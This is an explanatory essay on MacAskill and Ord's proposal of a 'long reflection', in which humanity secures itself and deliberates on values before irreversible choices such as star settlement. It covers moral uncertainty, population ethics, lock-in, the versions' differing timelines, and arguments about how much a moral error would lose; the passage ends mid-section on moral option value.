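# The Long Reflection: Resolving Moral Uncertainty Before Irreversible Choices

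## Moral uncertainty and the idea of waiting before irreversible choices

Humanity may one day settle other star systems, and it may not be able to undo that choice. Settlers would bring some view of which lives are good and whose interests count, most likely one descended from today's, and nobody could easily recall or reform settlements light-years apart. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord propose that before taking steps like this, humanity should make the risk of catastrophe very low and then think for a long time about what is valuable. They call this period the long reflection.

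MacAskill and Ord helped start effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. Their proposal belongs to the literature on longtermism. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues define longtermism in *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (2019) as the view that our actions today differ in value mainly because of their effects on the very long-term future. Anyone who wants that future to go well needs some account of what that means, and the philosophers who work on this question disagree.

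### Factual and moral uncertainty

Most uncertainty that people deal with is about facts. In the interview *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), MacAskill gives the example of a glass of beer that is 99% likely to be delicious and 1% likely to contain poison. The standard method is to calculate each option's expected value, by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results, and then take the option with the highest total. If the pleasure of the beer has a value of 1 and death has a value of −1,000, drinking has an expected value of 0.99 − 10, or about −9. Leaving the glass alone has a value of 0, so it is the better option, as it would be for any value of death below −99. A chemist could remove the uncertainty by testing the beer.

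People can know all the relevant facts and still be morally uncertain. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who has £20. She can eat at a pleasant restaurant or pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows exactly what the money would do in either case, but she may not know whether she has a duty to give it away, because she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers. Their other case is a government considering a carbon tax. Its members know that the tax would make people alive now somewhat poorer and would, on balance, benefit people in the future, but they don't know how to weigh one group against the other.

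In the interview, MacAskill complains that moral philosophers tend to behave like football fans, picking a favourite theory and then acting as though it were certainly true. He and his colleagues defend an approach closer to the one in the beer example. A decision-maker has some degree of belief, or credence, in each of several moral theories. Each theory rates the options by the strength of the reasons for choosing them, and by default the decision-maker should take the option with the highest average rating, weighted by credence. The book has other rules for theories that rank options without saying how much better one is than another.

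That method is for someone who has to act while still uncertain. If the choice can wait, they could also learn more first, and the long reflection applies that option to a whole civilisation.

### A disagreement that grows with the population

A decision to settle the stars would largely determine how many people ever live, so it falls under population ethics, the study of choices that change who comes into existence. Two theories in that field show how widely reasonable views can differ.

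The total view ranks populations by the sum of everyone's welfare. It therefore implies that adding lives barely worth living improves a population, which some people find hard to accept. The philosopher Thornley explains that critical-level views avoid this result by subtracting a fixed positive amount from each person's welfare before adding up. A life worth living then counts against a population if its welfare is below that amount.

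Suppose planners must choose between two settlements. The small settlement would have 10 people, each with a welfare of 10. The large one would have 50 people, each with a welfare of 3. A welfare of zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

| | Small settlement (10 people at 10) | Large settlement (50 people at 3) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 10 × 10 = 100 | 50 × 3 = 150 | Large |
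| Critical level of 2 | 10 × (10 − 2) = 80 | 50 × (3 − 2) = 50 | Small |
| Critical level of 4 | 10 × (10 − 4) = 60 | 50 × (3 − 4) = −50 | Small |

The ranking reverses once the critical level passes 1.25. At a critical level above 3, the large settlement is worse than an empty planet, although every person in it has a life worth living. Everyone in this dispute knows all the facts about both settlements. If each person in the table stands for a billion people, the gap between the verdicts is a billion times as large.

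Weighting the theories by credence gives an answer, but one that is sensitive to the assumptions. Suppose someone splits their credence equally between the total view and a critical level of 4, and the two theories measure value in the same units, which is contested. The small settlement then has an average value of 80 and the large one 50. The large settlement scores higher only if credence in the total view is above about 69%. MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris that deciding what credence to give a moral view is already an incredibly difficult question, and that answering it is simply the work of moral philosophy.

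There are more theories than these two. *Population ethics*, a survey on utilitarianism.net, covers five major approaches, including the average view, which looks at how well off people are on average. Greaves (2017) reports in *Population axiology* that all the existing theories face objections that look serious. This is because several theorems prove that no theory can satisfy all the conditions on certain lists, even though each condition is attractive on its own. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that, as the number of lives at stake grows, weighing theories by credence pushes a decision-maker towards whatever the total and critical-level views recommend, even when the decision-maker thinks those views unlikely. A choice as large as star settlement therefore depends heavily on whether there is a critical level and where it lies. MacAskill argues for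 the total view but adopts a low, positive critical level to account for moral uncertainty.

### Whether there is an answer to find

Moral realism is the view that moral questions have answers that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. If realism is true, there is a correct critical level (which may be zero), and people could all agree on the wrong one. Anti-realists deny that such answers exist. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), MacAskill divided his credence between realism and several forms of anti-realism. He gave about half to error theory, on which every claim that something is good, bad or obligatory is false. Of the remainder, he gave the most to a form of realism on which goodness and badness are properties of conscious experience, so that a person in pain learns directly that pain is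 bad. He gave smaller shares to subjectivism, on which what someone ought to do depends on what they want, and to non-cognitivism, on which "murder is wrong" expresses a feeling rather than a claim that could be true or false.

Moral realism and subjectivism give reflection different purposes. A realist reflects to discover which moral view is correct. On more refined versions of subjectivism, people ought to do what idealised versions of themselves, better informed and clearer in thought, would want them to do, so they reflect to find out what that is. "Moral uncertainty" covers both not knowing which moral view is correct and not knowing which one we would endorse after full reflection.

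### Ord's three phases

Ord made the long reflection part of a plan for humanity based on the idea of existential risk. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys that potential. It could be extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or an inescapable dystopia. A dark age that ended after some centuries would not qualify, however terrible it was.

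All three cases involve lock-in, a state in which some feature of the world, such as its values or institutions, stays fixed for a very long time and nobody can in practice reverse it. Lock-in need not be catastrophic, since the lasting feature could be a good one. Suppose star settlement followed the total view and filled planet after planet with populations like the large settlement in the table, and nobody could later change course. That outcome would be excellent on the total view, but worse than no future at all with a critical level of 4.

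Ord's plan has three phases:

1. Reach existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low.
2. Carry out the long reflection.
3. Achieve humanity's potential.

Existential security requires more than surviving the dangers of this century. *What is existential security*, a post on the EA Forum (a discussion site for effective altruists), gathers Ord's passages on the subject, including a calculation. If humanity cut existential risk to 1% per century and held it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average, only 5% of the time it has existed so far. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on, the risks would add up to no more than 10% over all of time, and the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 90.5%. According to the post, a constant risk could also be enough if it were very small. A risk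 of one in 100 trillion per year, for example, adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

Ord divides the work of this phase into two tasks. Humanity has to preserve its potential by dealing with the most pressing dangers, and protect that potential by changing its norms and institutions so that society is prepared for later dangers. He compares the first task to fighting the latest fire and the second to making sure fire never again poses a serious threat.

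In the second phase, people would work out what they are aiming for. Ord says they need enough confidence in the broad shape of that goal before each bold step that might be irreversible, such as genetic changes to human biology, but they don't need to settle every question in ethics. He likens the first two phases to drawing up a constitution for humanity. The third phase is everything that comes after, when people act on their conclusions.

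All of this treats humanity as a single agent. Ord asks what we would do if we were well enough coordinated and had humanity's long-term interests at heart, much as one might ask what a sensible person would do with a long life ahead of them. This perspective was a main theme of the book, and he had already presented it at a London conference in 2019, in a talk titled *Existential risk and the future of humanity*. Comparing humanity's lifespan to a person's, Ord places present-day humanity in its earliest infancy, because it is about 200,000 years old and the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years more. States and companies have conflicting aims, and no one can decide for everybody, but Ord first asks what humanity should do, and then how to get billions of people to do it.

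### Where the idea came from

MacAskill described the long reflection by name in the interview Wiblin and Harris published in January 2018. He was then finishing the book on moral uncertainty, and he presented the idea as one of its practical consequences. He argued that people in the past held abominable moral views with great confidence, as Aristotle did when he defended slavery, and that we probably hold some too. He concluded that we should put a lot of weight on moral information and on moral option value, the value of keeping choices open so that better-informed people can make them later. He pictured a world with practically no existential risk and far more intelligence and knowledge than ours, where perhaps 10 billion people spend 10,000 years debating what is of value. He compared this to the time a person should spend thinking before committing to a career.

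MacAskill returned to the idea in September 2018, when a Future of Life Institute interviewer asked him how anyone should align AI systems with human values if people are unsure which values are right. He proposed to "punt" the deepest part of that question: first get to safety, then build a society that keeps as many options open as possible, and then take perhaps a million years to answer it. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces his reply at length.

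The idea entered an academic research programme in February 2019, through the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute. The institute, an Oxford centre open from 2018 to July 2025, studied how to do the most good with limited resources. Greaves and colleagues gave the long reflection a short entry in the agenda under intergenerational governance, with spreading to the stars as the example of a decision that might have to wait. They took no position on the idea, but asked whether we are, or are likely to be, in a situation that warrants such a period, and how one would go about it.

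On the day *The Precipice* came out in March 2020, MichaelA posted the results of a search for everything public on the long reflection. He had found very few sources, the main ones being the two interviews. Ord's book placed the long reflection between achieving security and fulfilling humanity's potential. It also discussed "existential security" in full, a phrase MacAskill had used in passing in the September interview.

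MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which followed in August 2022, emphasizes lock-in. He compares history to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot, and warns that values could become fixed too early, either because the world's cultures merge into one or because a powerful AI enforces the values of whoever controls it. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes a passage from the book in which MacAskill says that if lock-in is coming anyway, we should push for the values that guide the future to be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory".

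## What the long reflection is and how its versions differ

MacAskill and Ord agree on the outline of the long reflection, in which humanity makes itself safe and then works out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps. They filled in the details at different times, mostly in interviews and a few pages of Ord's book. The versions differ in how long the period lasts, what people refrain from doing, what they continue to do, whether superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in all domains) comes first, and what ends the period.

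Ord gave the latest details in a reply to *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) by Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI safety. Dai argued that the name "long reflection" is misleading because it suggests that people mainly lack time to think. Dai thinks people have flaws that make them unfit to handle very powerful technology, and that correcting those flaws will take a long time. Ord answered the same year that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing, and he said more about timing than he had in *The Precipice*.

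| Version | Length | What waits | Superintelligence | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill in Wiblin and Harris, January 2018 | 10,000 years, or tens of thousands | Moving to the stars, or building civilisation in one particular way | Not mentioned, but people have "vast intelligence" to draw on | An account of what is of value, or a compromise |
| MacAskill in the Future of Life Institute interview, September 2018 | Perhaps a million years | Anything that closes off many options | Comes after AI that can run the economy | Agreement on an answer, or a compromise |
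| Greaves and colleagues, 2019 | Perhaps tens of thousands of years | Irreversible decisions of immense importance, such as spreading to the stars | Not mentioned, but perhaps with "improved cognitive ability" | Not specified |
| Ord, *The Precipice*, 2020 | Centuries or more | Steps that could fix much of the future | Not explicit | A final answer, or the best conciliation between views |
| Ord's reply to Dai, 2026 | Ideally thousands of years | Radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence or settling the galaxy | Comes before it | As in 2020 |

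### From centuries to a million years

The EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* collects most of these figures and adds one from Dai, who wrote in 2019 of "thousands or millions of years". MacAskill reached his figure by scaling up from a person choosing a career. He asked how long that person should first reflect on their values, and Wiblin suggested at least a few minutes, or at least 0.1% of the whole time. MacAskill agreed with at least a few minutes and said the equivalent for a civilisation that may last billions of years is tens of thousands of years.

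The arithmetic works if the future is long enough. Ten thousand years is a millionth of 10 billion years, and a millionth of an 80,000-hour career is just under five minutes. But Wiblin's two suggestions are far apart. A tenth of a percent of the same career is 80 hours, or two working weeks. A tenth of a percent of a billion years is a million years, the figure MacAskill used eight months later. The comparison can produce either ten thousand or a million years, depending on how long the future is and how careful the person is about their career.

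The career analogy also shows only that the wait would be short relative to what follows, not how much thinking the question needs. Most people would want more than five minutes to choose a career. And people who choose a career go on to have it themselves, whereas 10,000 years is about 400 generations, so the people who finish the long reflection would be very distant descendants of those who began it.

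Ord called his figure a guess and said it depended on the size of the decision. In the passage that MichaelA quotes from *The Precipice*, Ord suggests reflecting for centuries or more before making major irreversible changes. Other galaxies would take millions of years to reach, so people planning to settle them could think for even longer. In 2026 he gave a figure of thousands of years, with an upper bound in the millions. His reason is that moral thinking has improved a great deal over the past three thousand years, even though few people were free to pursue it, and he expects it to keep improving if humanity avoids getting stuck.

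### What waits and what carries on

Ord would delay only technologies and choices that might cause an existential catastrophe. People would hold each one back until they were sure the risk was low, found a low-risk version, or established that the risk was unavoidable. They would then adopt the ones they judged worth having, so the restrictions could lift one at a time during the reflection. Critics have sometimes taken the proposal to mean a general halt. In his reply to Dai, Ord says the economist Robin Hanson attacked a straw man, a ban on all new technologies and choices until someone proves them safe or the whole reflection ends. Ord says that neither he nor MacAskill ever proposed this.

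Ord wrote in 2020 that life and progress in most areas would continue during the long reflection. He offered the Renaissance as a model, since it spanned several centuries and many fields. In 2026 he added that the period should include scientific work on what humanity could achieve by different routes and what people would have to give up for each. Not everyone would have to become a philosopher. When a reader worried that only a totalitarian world government could make 10 billion people debate ethics for 10,000 years, MichaelA suggested two milder readings of MacAskill's figure of 10 billion. It might be the interested part of a larger population, or it might include everyone who contributes indirectly by keeping the economy going.

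The versions can conflict over whether to enhance human intelligence during the long reflection. MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris that higher intelligence, better empathy and more knowledge of the world are good on practically any moral view, so a society could pursue them without prejudging the outcome. Greaves and colleagues likewise mention improved cognitive ability as a possible aid. Ord, however, lists genetic changes to human biology among the steps that people should think hard about first. Better schools would be compatible with both views. But if raising intelligence required editing the genomes of future generations, people in MacAskill's version would use the edits to help them reflect, while people in Ord's would first reflect on whether to make them.

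The two also differ on how organised the period would be. MacAskill described a "research project" and wanted much more work on how to structure it. Ord doesn't want a formal structure. He has in mind the messy process by which philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have already changed people's moral views, and he worries that formalising it would make it easier to get stuck in a trap. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on Ord's book, raises a difficulty with the Renaissance example that applies here too. Most people alive at the time took no part in the Renaissance, and it isn't clear that humanity chose it rather than stumbling into it. If the long reflection has no organisers and looks from day to day like ordinary intellectual life, it differs from the last three thousand years in that people are safe from catastrophe and deliberately hold back from radical steps.

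### Before or after superintelligence

Dai asked Ord whether the long reflection should come before or after superintelligence, because *The Precipice* was not fully explicit. Dai remembered it as coming before, and still found that the most plausible reading. Ord replied that he had pictured it as coming before, and that he thought MacAskill had too. Part of his reason is that building superintelligence is dangerous and nobody has to do it. In an ideally managed world, he says, people would instead develop many narrower and safer tools to help them think, like Wikipedia, theorem provers, and the mathematics software Mathematica.

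That settles what Ord meant, but MacAskill's words from 2018 are harder to reconcile with it. In January of that year, he described a world with far greater technological power than ours and "vast intelligence compared to what we have now", and called its inhabitants "humanity, or post-humanity". He might have meant superintelligent AI, or enhanced humans with good software.

MacAskill was less ambiguous in the September interview. He imagined that engineers had learned to control AI and that obedient AI systems were running the economy. He said it would be reckless to tell those systems to figure out what is right and then do it, even though he is sympathetic to moral realism. Instead, the AIs should do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create new kinds of moral experience for people to learn from. Humans should keep the final judgement or pass it to the AIs gradually, perhaps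 over a very long time. The interviewer then summed up that people would first solve the technical problem of control on the way to human-level AI and possibly superintelligence, and that the long reflection would follow. MacAskill replied, "Yeah, then comes the million years of philosophy".

MacAskill did not use the word "superintelligence" in this exchange, but he accepted a summary in which it might already exist. The AIs in his scenario can run an economy and contribute original arguments in ethics, which makes them far more capable than Wikipedia and Mathematica, so supposing that they are a large collection of narrow tools does not easily reconcile the two accounts. Ord may know from conversation that MacAskill had something else in mind. The published record, however, supports two different versions. Ord's comes before superintelligence and needs a world that can refrain from building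 it for centuries. MacAskill's comes after very capable AI, is at least compatible with superintelligence, and needs a world that has kept control of the very powerful AI it has built.

### What would end it

The fullest account of how the long reflection would end is in *The Precipice*, in a passage that *Reading List Preview* reproduces. Ord's ultimate aim is a final answer to which future would be best for humanity. This means the true answer if moral claims can be true, and otherwise the answer people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If reason can't resolve some disputes, people should look for the future that best reconciles the remaining views. A note discusses deals in which groups with different worldviews divide the galaxies among themselves.

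MacAskill has a similar fallback. If people could not settle some fundamental question, part of civilisation might pursue art and human flourishing while other parts pursued pure bliss. In the Future of Life Institute interview he mentioned giving each of 10 billion people an equal share of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and letting them trade. He thought this would turn out fairly well but might not be the best procedure, because many of the owners might miss the correct moral view, if there is one. He also saw the outcome of reflection as evidence about moral realism. If very well-informed people with a vast amount of time still failed to agree, he would become more doubtful that there was a fact to find.

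In a 2020 interview, quoted by a commenter on MichaelA's post, Ord said that the long reflection should end in a conclusion you would expect people in a thousand years to agree with, not just one that stops today's factions from fighting. That is a demanding standard, but a society need not meet it on every question before acting. Ord asks only for enough confidence in the broad shape of the goal before each bold step, so on his account a society could take a particular step long before the inquiry ends.

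### Viatopia, a pause and other neighbouring ideas

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one case of a broader idea, viatopia. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, he defines it as a halfway stage from which society is heading for a future close to the best possible, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to the position of a teenager who doesn't know what they want to do in life but knows that a good education will keep their options open. Utopians choose a final destination and aim for it, which MacAskill thinks has gone badly in the past. Protopians, a term he takes from the futurist Kevin Kelly, fix the most urgent problem and then the next one, which gives them no way to decide whether to speed AI up for medical cures or slow it down for safety. Viatopians try to give society what it would need for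 almost any good destination. MacAskill's provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, very low catastrophic risk, and collective debate in which better arguments win out over time.

MacAskill describes the long reflection as one proposal for what a viatopia would look like, and says there may be others. A society might be on track because its institutions reliably correct mistakes, without ever setting aside a period for reflection. A society could also be in a long reflection without being a viatopia. A commenter on Dai's post points out that such a society might be less secure than a viatopia has to be. It might also be reflecting badly, in which case it would not be on track for anything very good. MacAskill offers viatopia as a guide for the transition to superintelligence, but Dai reads it as a state that comes afterwards. If Dai is right,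 MacAskill again allows the long reflection to come after superintelligence when he calls it a possible viatopia.

An AI pause is narrower than a long reflection. It would stop the development of more advanced AI, and Dai complains that the phrase leaves out how long the pause should last and what it is for. Another commenter answered that this vagueness is intentional, because people with competing ideas about the long-term solution all need time to develop those ideas and choose between them. So someone can support a pause without any interest in moral philosophy, and can favour ending it as soon as engineers know how to build AI safely. Ord's long reflection would include a delay to superintelligence, but it would continue after superintelligence became safe to build, because choices such as settling the galaxy would remain. MacAskill's 2018 version doesn't depend on a pause.

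Dai's alternative reverses Ord's order. Ord wants humanity to secure itself against catastrophe and then reflect. Dai doubts that humanity can be secure until it has mostly corrected itself, because flawed people might steer the process somewhere bad, or become overconfident and end it early. Ord accepts that "first remove the traps, then reflect" is a simplification, but he still thinks the order is roughly right and expects traps like those Dai describes to develop slowly enough for people to notice them.

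Coherent extrapolated volition is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, and act on that. It would predict the result of a reflection that nobody had carried out, whereas in a long reflection people do the thinking themselves and can look at the arguments. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, MacAskill separated the problem of making AI serve what society wants from the problem of working out what society ought to do. The interviewer suggested extrapolated volition as an answer to the first problem. MacAskill said he didn't know much about it but had always found it under-defined. He is happy to add up people's preferences, but he said his own are incomplete and almost certainly cyclical, as when someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and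 it's unclear what an idealised version of such preferences would be. The long reflection is his answer to the second problem. He thinks it would be a mistake to solve that one by adding up everyone's moral views, because wrong views should ideally get no weight.

Supporters of a "deep reflection" still want a period of reflection, but a shorter one. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, accepts Ord's case for careful thought before anyone transforms the universe, but rejects freezing progress for 1,000 years while people reflect as untenable. Its author expects AI-assisted reflection to achieve more in a few years than humans could in 1,000. The plan relies on superintelligence to do much of the thinking, so it differs from Ord's version in the order of events as well as in length.

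### Two hard cases

Suppose engineers build a superintelligent AI they can control, and governments agree to leave other star systems alone for ten years. During that time, millions of copies of the AI do more moral philosophy than humans ever have. Is this a long reflection?

By Ord's account, this is not a long reflection. People have already taken one of the steps he wanted them to delay, and ten years is far below even his lowest figure. They also couldn't observe whether the conclusions hold up over time, although the AIs might try to predict it.

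On MacAskill's 2018 account, the order of events is acceptable, and the short duration may be too. He presented 10,000 years as a short time for such a long-lived civilisation, never as a minimum, and he told the Future of Life Institute that we should take as long as we need. Who judges the results matters more. If the AIs decide what is right and then do it, this is the plan he called reckless, although he allowed for a gradual transfer of judgement to AI over a much longer time. If humans decide, they have ten years to absorb the work. Someone who reads one book a week would finish about 520 in that time, so people would have to take most of the AIs' philosophy on trust or in summary. The ten-year case therefore counts as a compressed form of MacAskill's proposal only if people can understand the main arguments well enough to reject them.

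A society could make itself safe and debate its values seriously for thousands of years, as in a long reflection, but start settling other star systems in the first century. Some people prefer this. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* objected that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people test them against the world, and concluded that moral reflection should run in parallel with expansion and not delay it much. In his *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024), Will Aldred finds it plausible that humanity should start expanding before the reflection ends. He also quotes the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who suggests that reflection may not be a distinct phase and could continue into the deep future, taking up new and perhaps local questions as they arise.

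By the definition used here, though, this society is not carrying out a long reflection, because it has stopped waiting. MacAskill, Ord, and Greaves and colleagues all give spreading to the stars as an example of what should be postponed. Distance makes the problem worse, because a settlement 50 light-years away would need 100 years to send a question home and receive an answer. In three centuries of debate it could complete only three exchanges, while its founders' values would shape everything it built.

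The verdict would change if the society had first reached enough confidence about settlement in particular, because Ord's version would then permit settlement even with other questions still open. It would also change if the society settled only places from which it could realistically withdraw, such as a research base on Mars, because that step would be reversible.

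## The argument for waiting, premise by premise

In 2018 Wiblin asked MacAskill whether his view was that humanity should grow and then hand whole planets over to academic philosophers. MacAskill granted that it might sound self-serving for a moral philosopher to call moral philosophy so important. But he thought the conclusion followed if you take moral uncertainty seriously and believe that people can make progress in ethics, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The passages that MichaelA collected from MacAskill and Ord contain the material for a fuller version:

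1. We are probably making grave moral errors without knowing it.
2. Humanity will face some choices that it cannot undo.
3. A moral error in one of those choices would forfeit most of what humanity could achieve.
4. Reflection can make such errors less likely.
5. The delay costs little compared with what an error would lose.
6. So humanity should reflect before it makes those choices.

Three later sections discuss which choices are irreversible (premise 2), whether long reflection improves people's values (premise 4), and what would be lost by waiting (premise 5). The argument also assumes that humanity could wait if it decided to, and two more sections discuss whether this is true.

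To support premise 5, MacAskill again compares the wait with the length of the future. The stars will burn for roughly a hundred trillion years, and a million years is a hundred-millionth of that. Gloor (2018), a critic, similarly argues in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* that a delay to space settlement matters very little compared with how well the settlement goes, unless the delay lasts millions of years. Neither comparison includes the risk that humanity destroys itself while it waits.

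### Past error and present error

The evidence for premise 1 is mostly historical. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out that since farming began, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid rank by birth. Moral beliefs, not a shortage of resources, kept these arrangements going, and often even the victims did not see that the arrangements were wrong. Aristotle, for example, thought slavery was justified on the grounds that some people could not have good things in life without it. His view can't be put down to stupidity or indifference. MacAskill describes him as brilliant, morally committed and ahead of his time on many issues.

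*For A Deep Reflection* applies this record to space settlement. Settlers who left a few hundred years ago might have spread slavery across the galaxy, and those who left sixty years ago would have taken segregation with them. Earlier societies also believed that they had avoided serious moral error, so our own confidence is poor evidence that we have.

Factory farming is the usual candidate for a present-day equivalent. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, tens of billions of animals live in misery every year, and their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. They also cite other candidates. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, over 100 times the number of homicides. Cosmopolitans see millions of children dying of diseases that are easy to prevent. Environmentalists see mass extinction, and on most religious views the majority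 of people follow the wrong faith or none. These groups can't all be right, but if any of them is, a catastrophe is under way that most people either don't see or tolerate.

Moral failure gives humanity a reason to stop and think only when it comes from mistaken beliefs, such as Aristotle's view that some people are slaves by nature. People already know that it is bad when a child dies of malaria and mostly don't pay to prevent it, so more reflection might change nothing in such cases.

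Even then, past error alone does not show that waiting is the cure. Aristotle spent his life reflecting and still got slavery wrong. One reader of MichaelA's post suggested that Aristotle would probably have changed his mind if someone had shown him modern production lines making good things without slaves. If so, better ethics might not have corrected him. Also, if values had merely drifted without improving, people today would still think their ancestors were mistaken, because they would judge them by the newer values. History therefore supports premise 1 much better than premise 4, which needs evidence that reflection caused the changes in values and that those changes were improvements.

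*For A Deep Reflection* gives a quick argument for premise 4. Anyone who doubts that more reflection would improve big decisions should probably want less of it than we have now, since it would be a coincidence if the present amount were exactly right, and few people want less. But the benefits of reflection might level off. Someone could think that ten years of careful thought about settling space would be far better than none, and that the next 9,990 would add almost nothing. That person would have no reason to want a long reflection or to want less reflection than we have today.

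### How much a moral error would lose

Premise 3 is a strong claim, because people can make serious mistakes and still keep most of what matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend something close to it. They argue that on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures comes anywhere near the best humanity could do, and that people will probably miss that range unless they deliberately aim for it.

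Moorhouse and MacAskill measure futures on a scale where extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, scores 1. A future that scores at least 0.5 is "mostly-great", and one that scores at least 0.9 is near-best, or a "eutopia". The scores come from comparing gambles, so a future scores below 0.5 if a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain. Anyone who says that some pleasant future would lose most of what humanity could achieve therefore has to prefer the coin toss. They admit that this is not intuitively obvious.

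Their test case is a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war, hardly any animal suffering, and Earth is a natural paradise. This future could lack most of the value that was possible without anyone living there noticing, even though many people would call it ideal. On the total view, for example, its population is far too small.

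Society could also give digital minds too few rights or too many. If people own digital minds like software, those minds may have much worse lives than they could have had. If digital minds get full voting rights and multiply faster than humans, they will soon control society, which would be a disaster if human values are distinctively important in some way.

Another risk comes from disagreement about what wellbeing is. It might consist of pleasant experiences, of getting what one wants, or of a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. The disagreement makes little practical difference today, because money, education and health help people on all three accounts. A civilisation that could design new minds would have to choose between these accounts. It might fill planets with machines that feel bliss and do nothing else, which would be nearly worthless if knowledge and friendship are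 essential to a good life. Filling the planets with people who strive, learn and love would waste most of the resources if only pleasant experience matters.

A single flaw can reduce a future's value this much if that value is the product of several factors rather than their average. Suppose a future scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth. The average is 0.82, but the product is 0.1. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, five factors each take a random value between 0 and 1, and the expected product is about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, while one at the 99.9th scores about 0.48. If we treat 0.48 as the best feasible result, only about 1.5% of futures score at least half that.

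This result depends almost entirely on the decision to multiply. If we averaged the same five random numbers, the median future would score 0.5. Since no future can score more than 1, at least half of them would be mostly-great. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication with the case of a person whose life goes well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression. They suggest that this person's overall wellbeing may be closer to that of an ordinary life than to that of the best lives. That seems right about pain. They also give the example of a civilisation of happy and free people who are all clones, but it is less clear that it would fall far short for that reason.

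### Bounded and unbounded views

Moorhouse and MacAskill also have a more technical argument that doesn't depend on multiplying. They sort moral views by how much value humanity could create with more resources. On an unbounded linear view, twice the resources can produce twice the value, without limit. Humanity could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. To get close to the best possible outcome, a society would also have to put its resources to almost exactly the right use, because the best uses are probably far better than nearly all the others. As partial support, they cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

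On a bounded view, value approaches a ceiling. Whether a modest future is already close to it depends largely on how the view combines good and bad. Suppose the largest feasible civilisation has a million star systems, each either as good as common-sense utopia or equally bad. On the unbounded view, we subtract the number of bad systems from the number of good ones and divide by a million. On the bounded views, *n* systems have a value of *n*/(*n* + 1), so the first is worth 0.5 and all the rest together add less than 0.5. We can apply this formula to the good and bad systems separately and then subtract, or subtract before applying it.

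| Future | Unbounded | Bounded, good and bad counted separately | Bounded, bad subtracted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good system and nothing else | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A million good systems | 1 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| 999,999 good systems and one bad | Almost 1 | Just under 0.5 | Almost 1 |

If we count good and bad separately, a single happy star system is enough for a mostly-great future, but one miserable system among a million spoils it. All three futures are mostly-great only if we subtract the bad from the good first. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that subtracting first has strange results. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel out a million galaxies of happiness, the total is no better than extinction, yet adding one happy star system would make it mostly-great.

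Another bounded view caps the value of the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations. Humanity could then change the total only slightly, and the value curve is almost straight over such a small range. In practice, this view therefore has the same implications as the unbounded one.

The people most likely to reject premise 3 therefore hold that the value humanity can add has a low upper limit, and that enough good makes up for the bad. Many people may believe something like this without having worked it out, because they care mainly that people get to live the lives they want. Others deny that we can put futures on a single numerical scale, and the argument doesn't apply to their views. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse adds that a future with only a tiny fraction of the best future's value could still be our own world with all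 the harm and pain removed.

Uncertainty between these views can also weaken the premise. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, someone divides their credence equally among an unbounded view, on which common-sense utopia scores 0.0001, and two bounded views, on which it scores 0.8. The average is about 0.53, which makes common-sense utopia mostly-great. They reject this way of averaging because it depends on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, so someone using this method would have had to cut the unbounded view's weight to less than a billionth of what it was. The methods Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible give unbounded views more influence, but they call such comparisons "very thorny" and draw no strong conclusion.

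I would not rest the whole case for waiting on such a contested claim, and supporters don't have to.

A weaker version of premise 3, that moral errors are harmful but not ruinous, still gives humanity some reason to wait, but humanity would have to be more confident of surviving the delay.

### What it is worth to learn first

Moral option value is the value of keeping choices open for better-informed people. Suppose humanity can settle the stars in one of two ways and cannot change course afterwards. The right way has a value of 1 and the wrong way a value of 0. People who choose now have a 0.5 probability of being right, and people who choose after a long reflection have a 0.8 probability. If a catastrophe happens during the wait, the value is 0.

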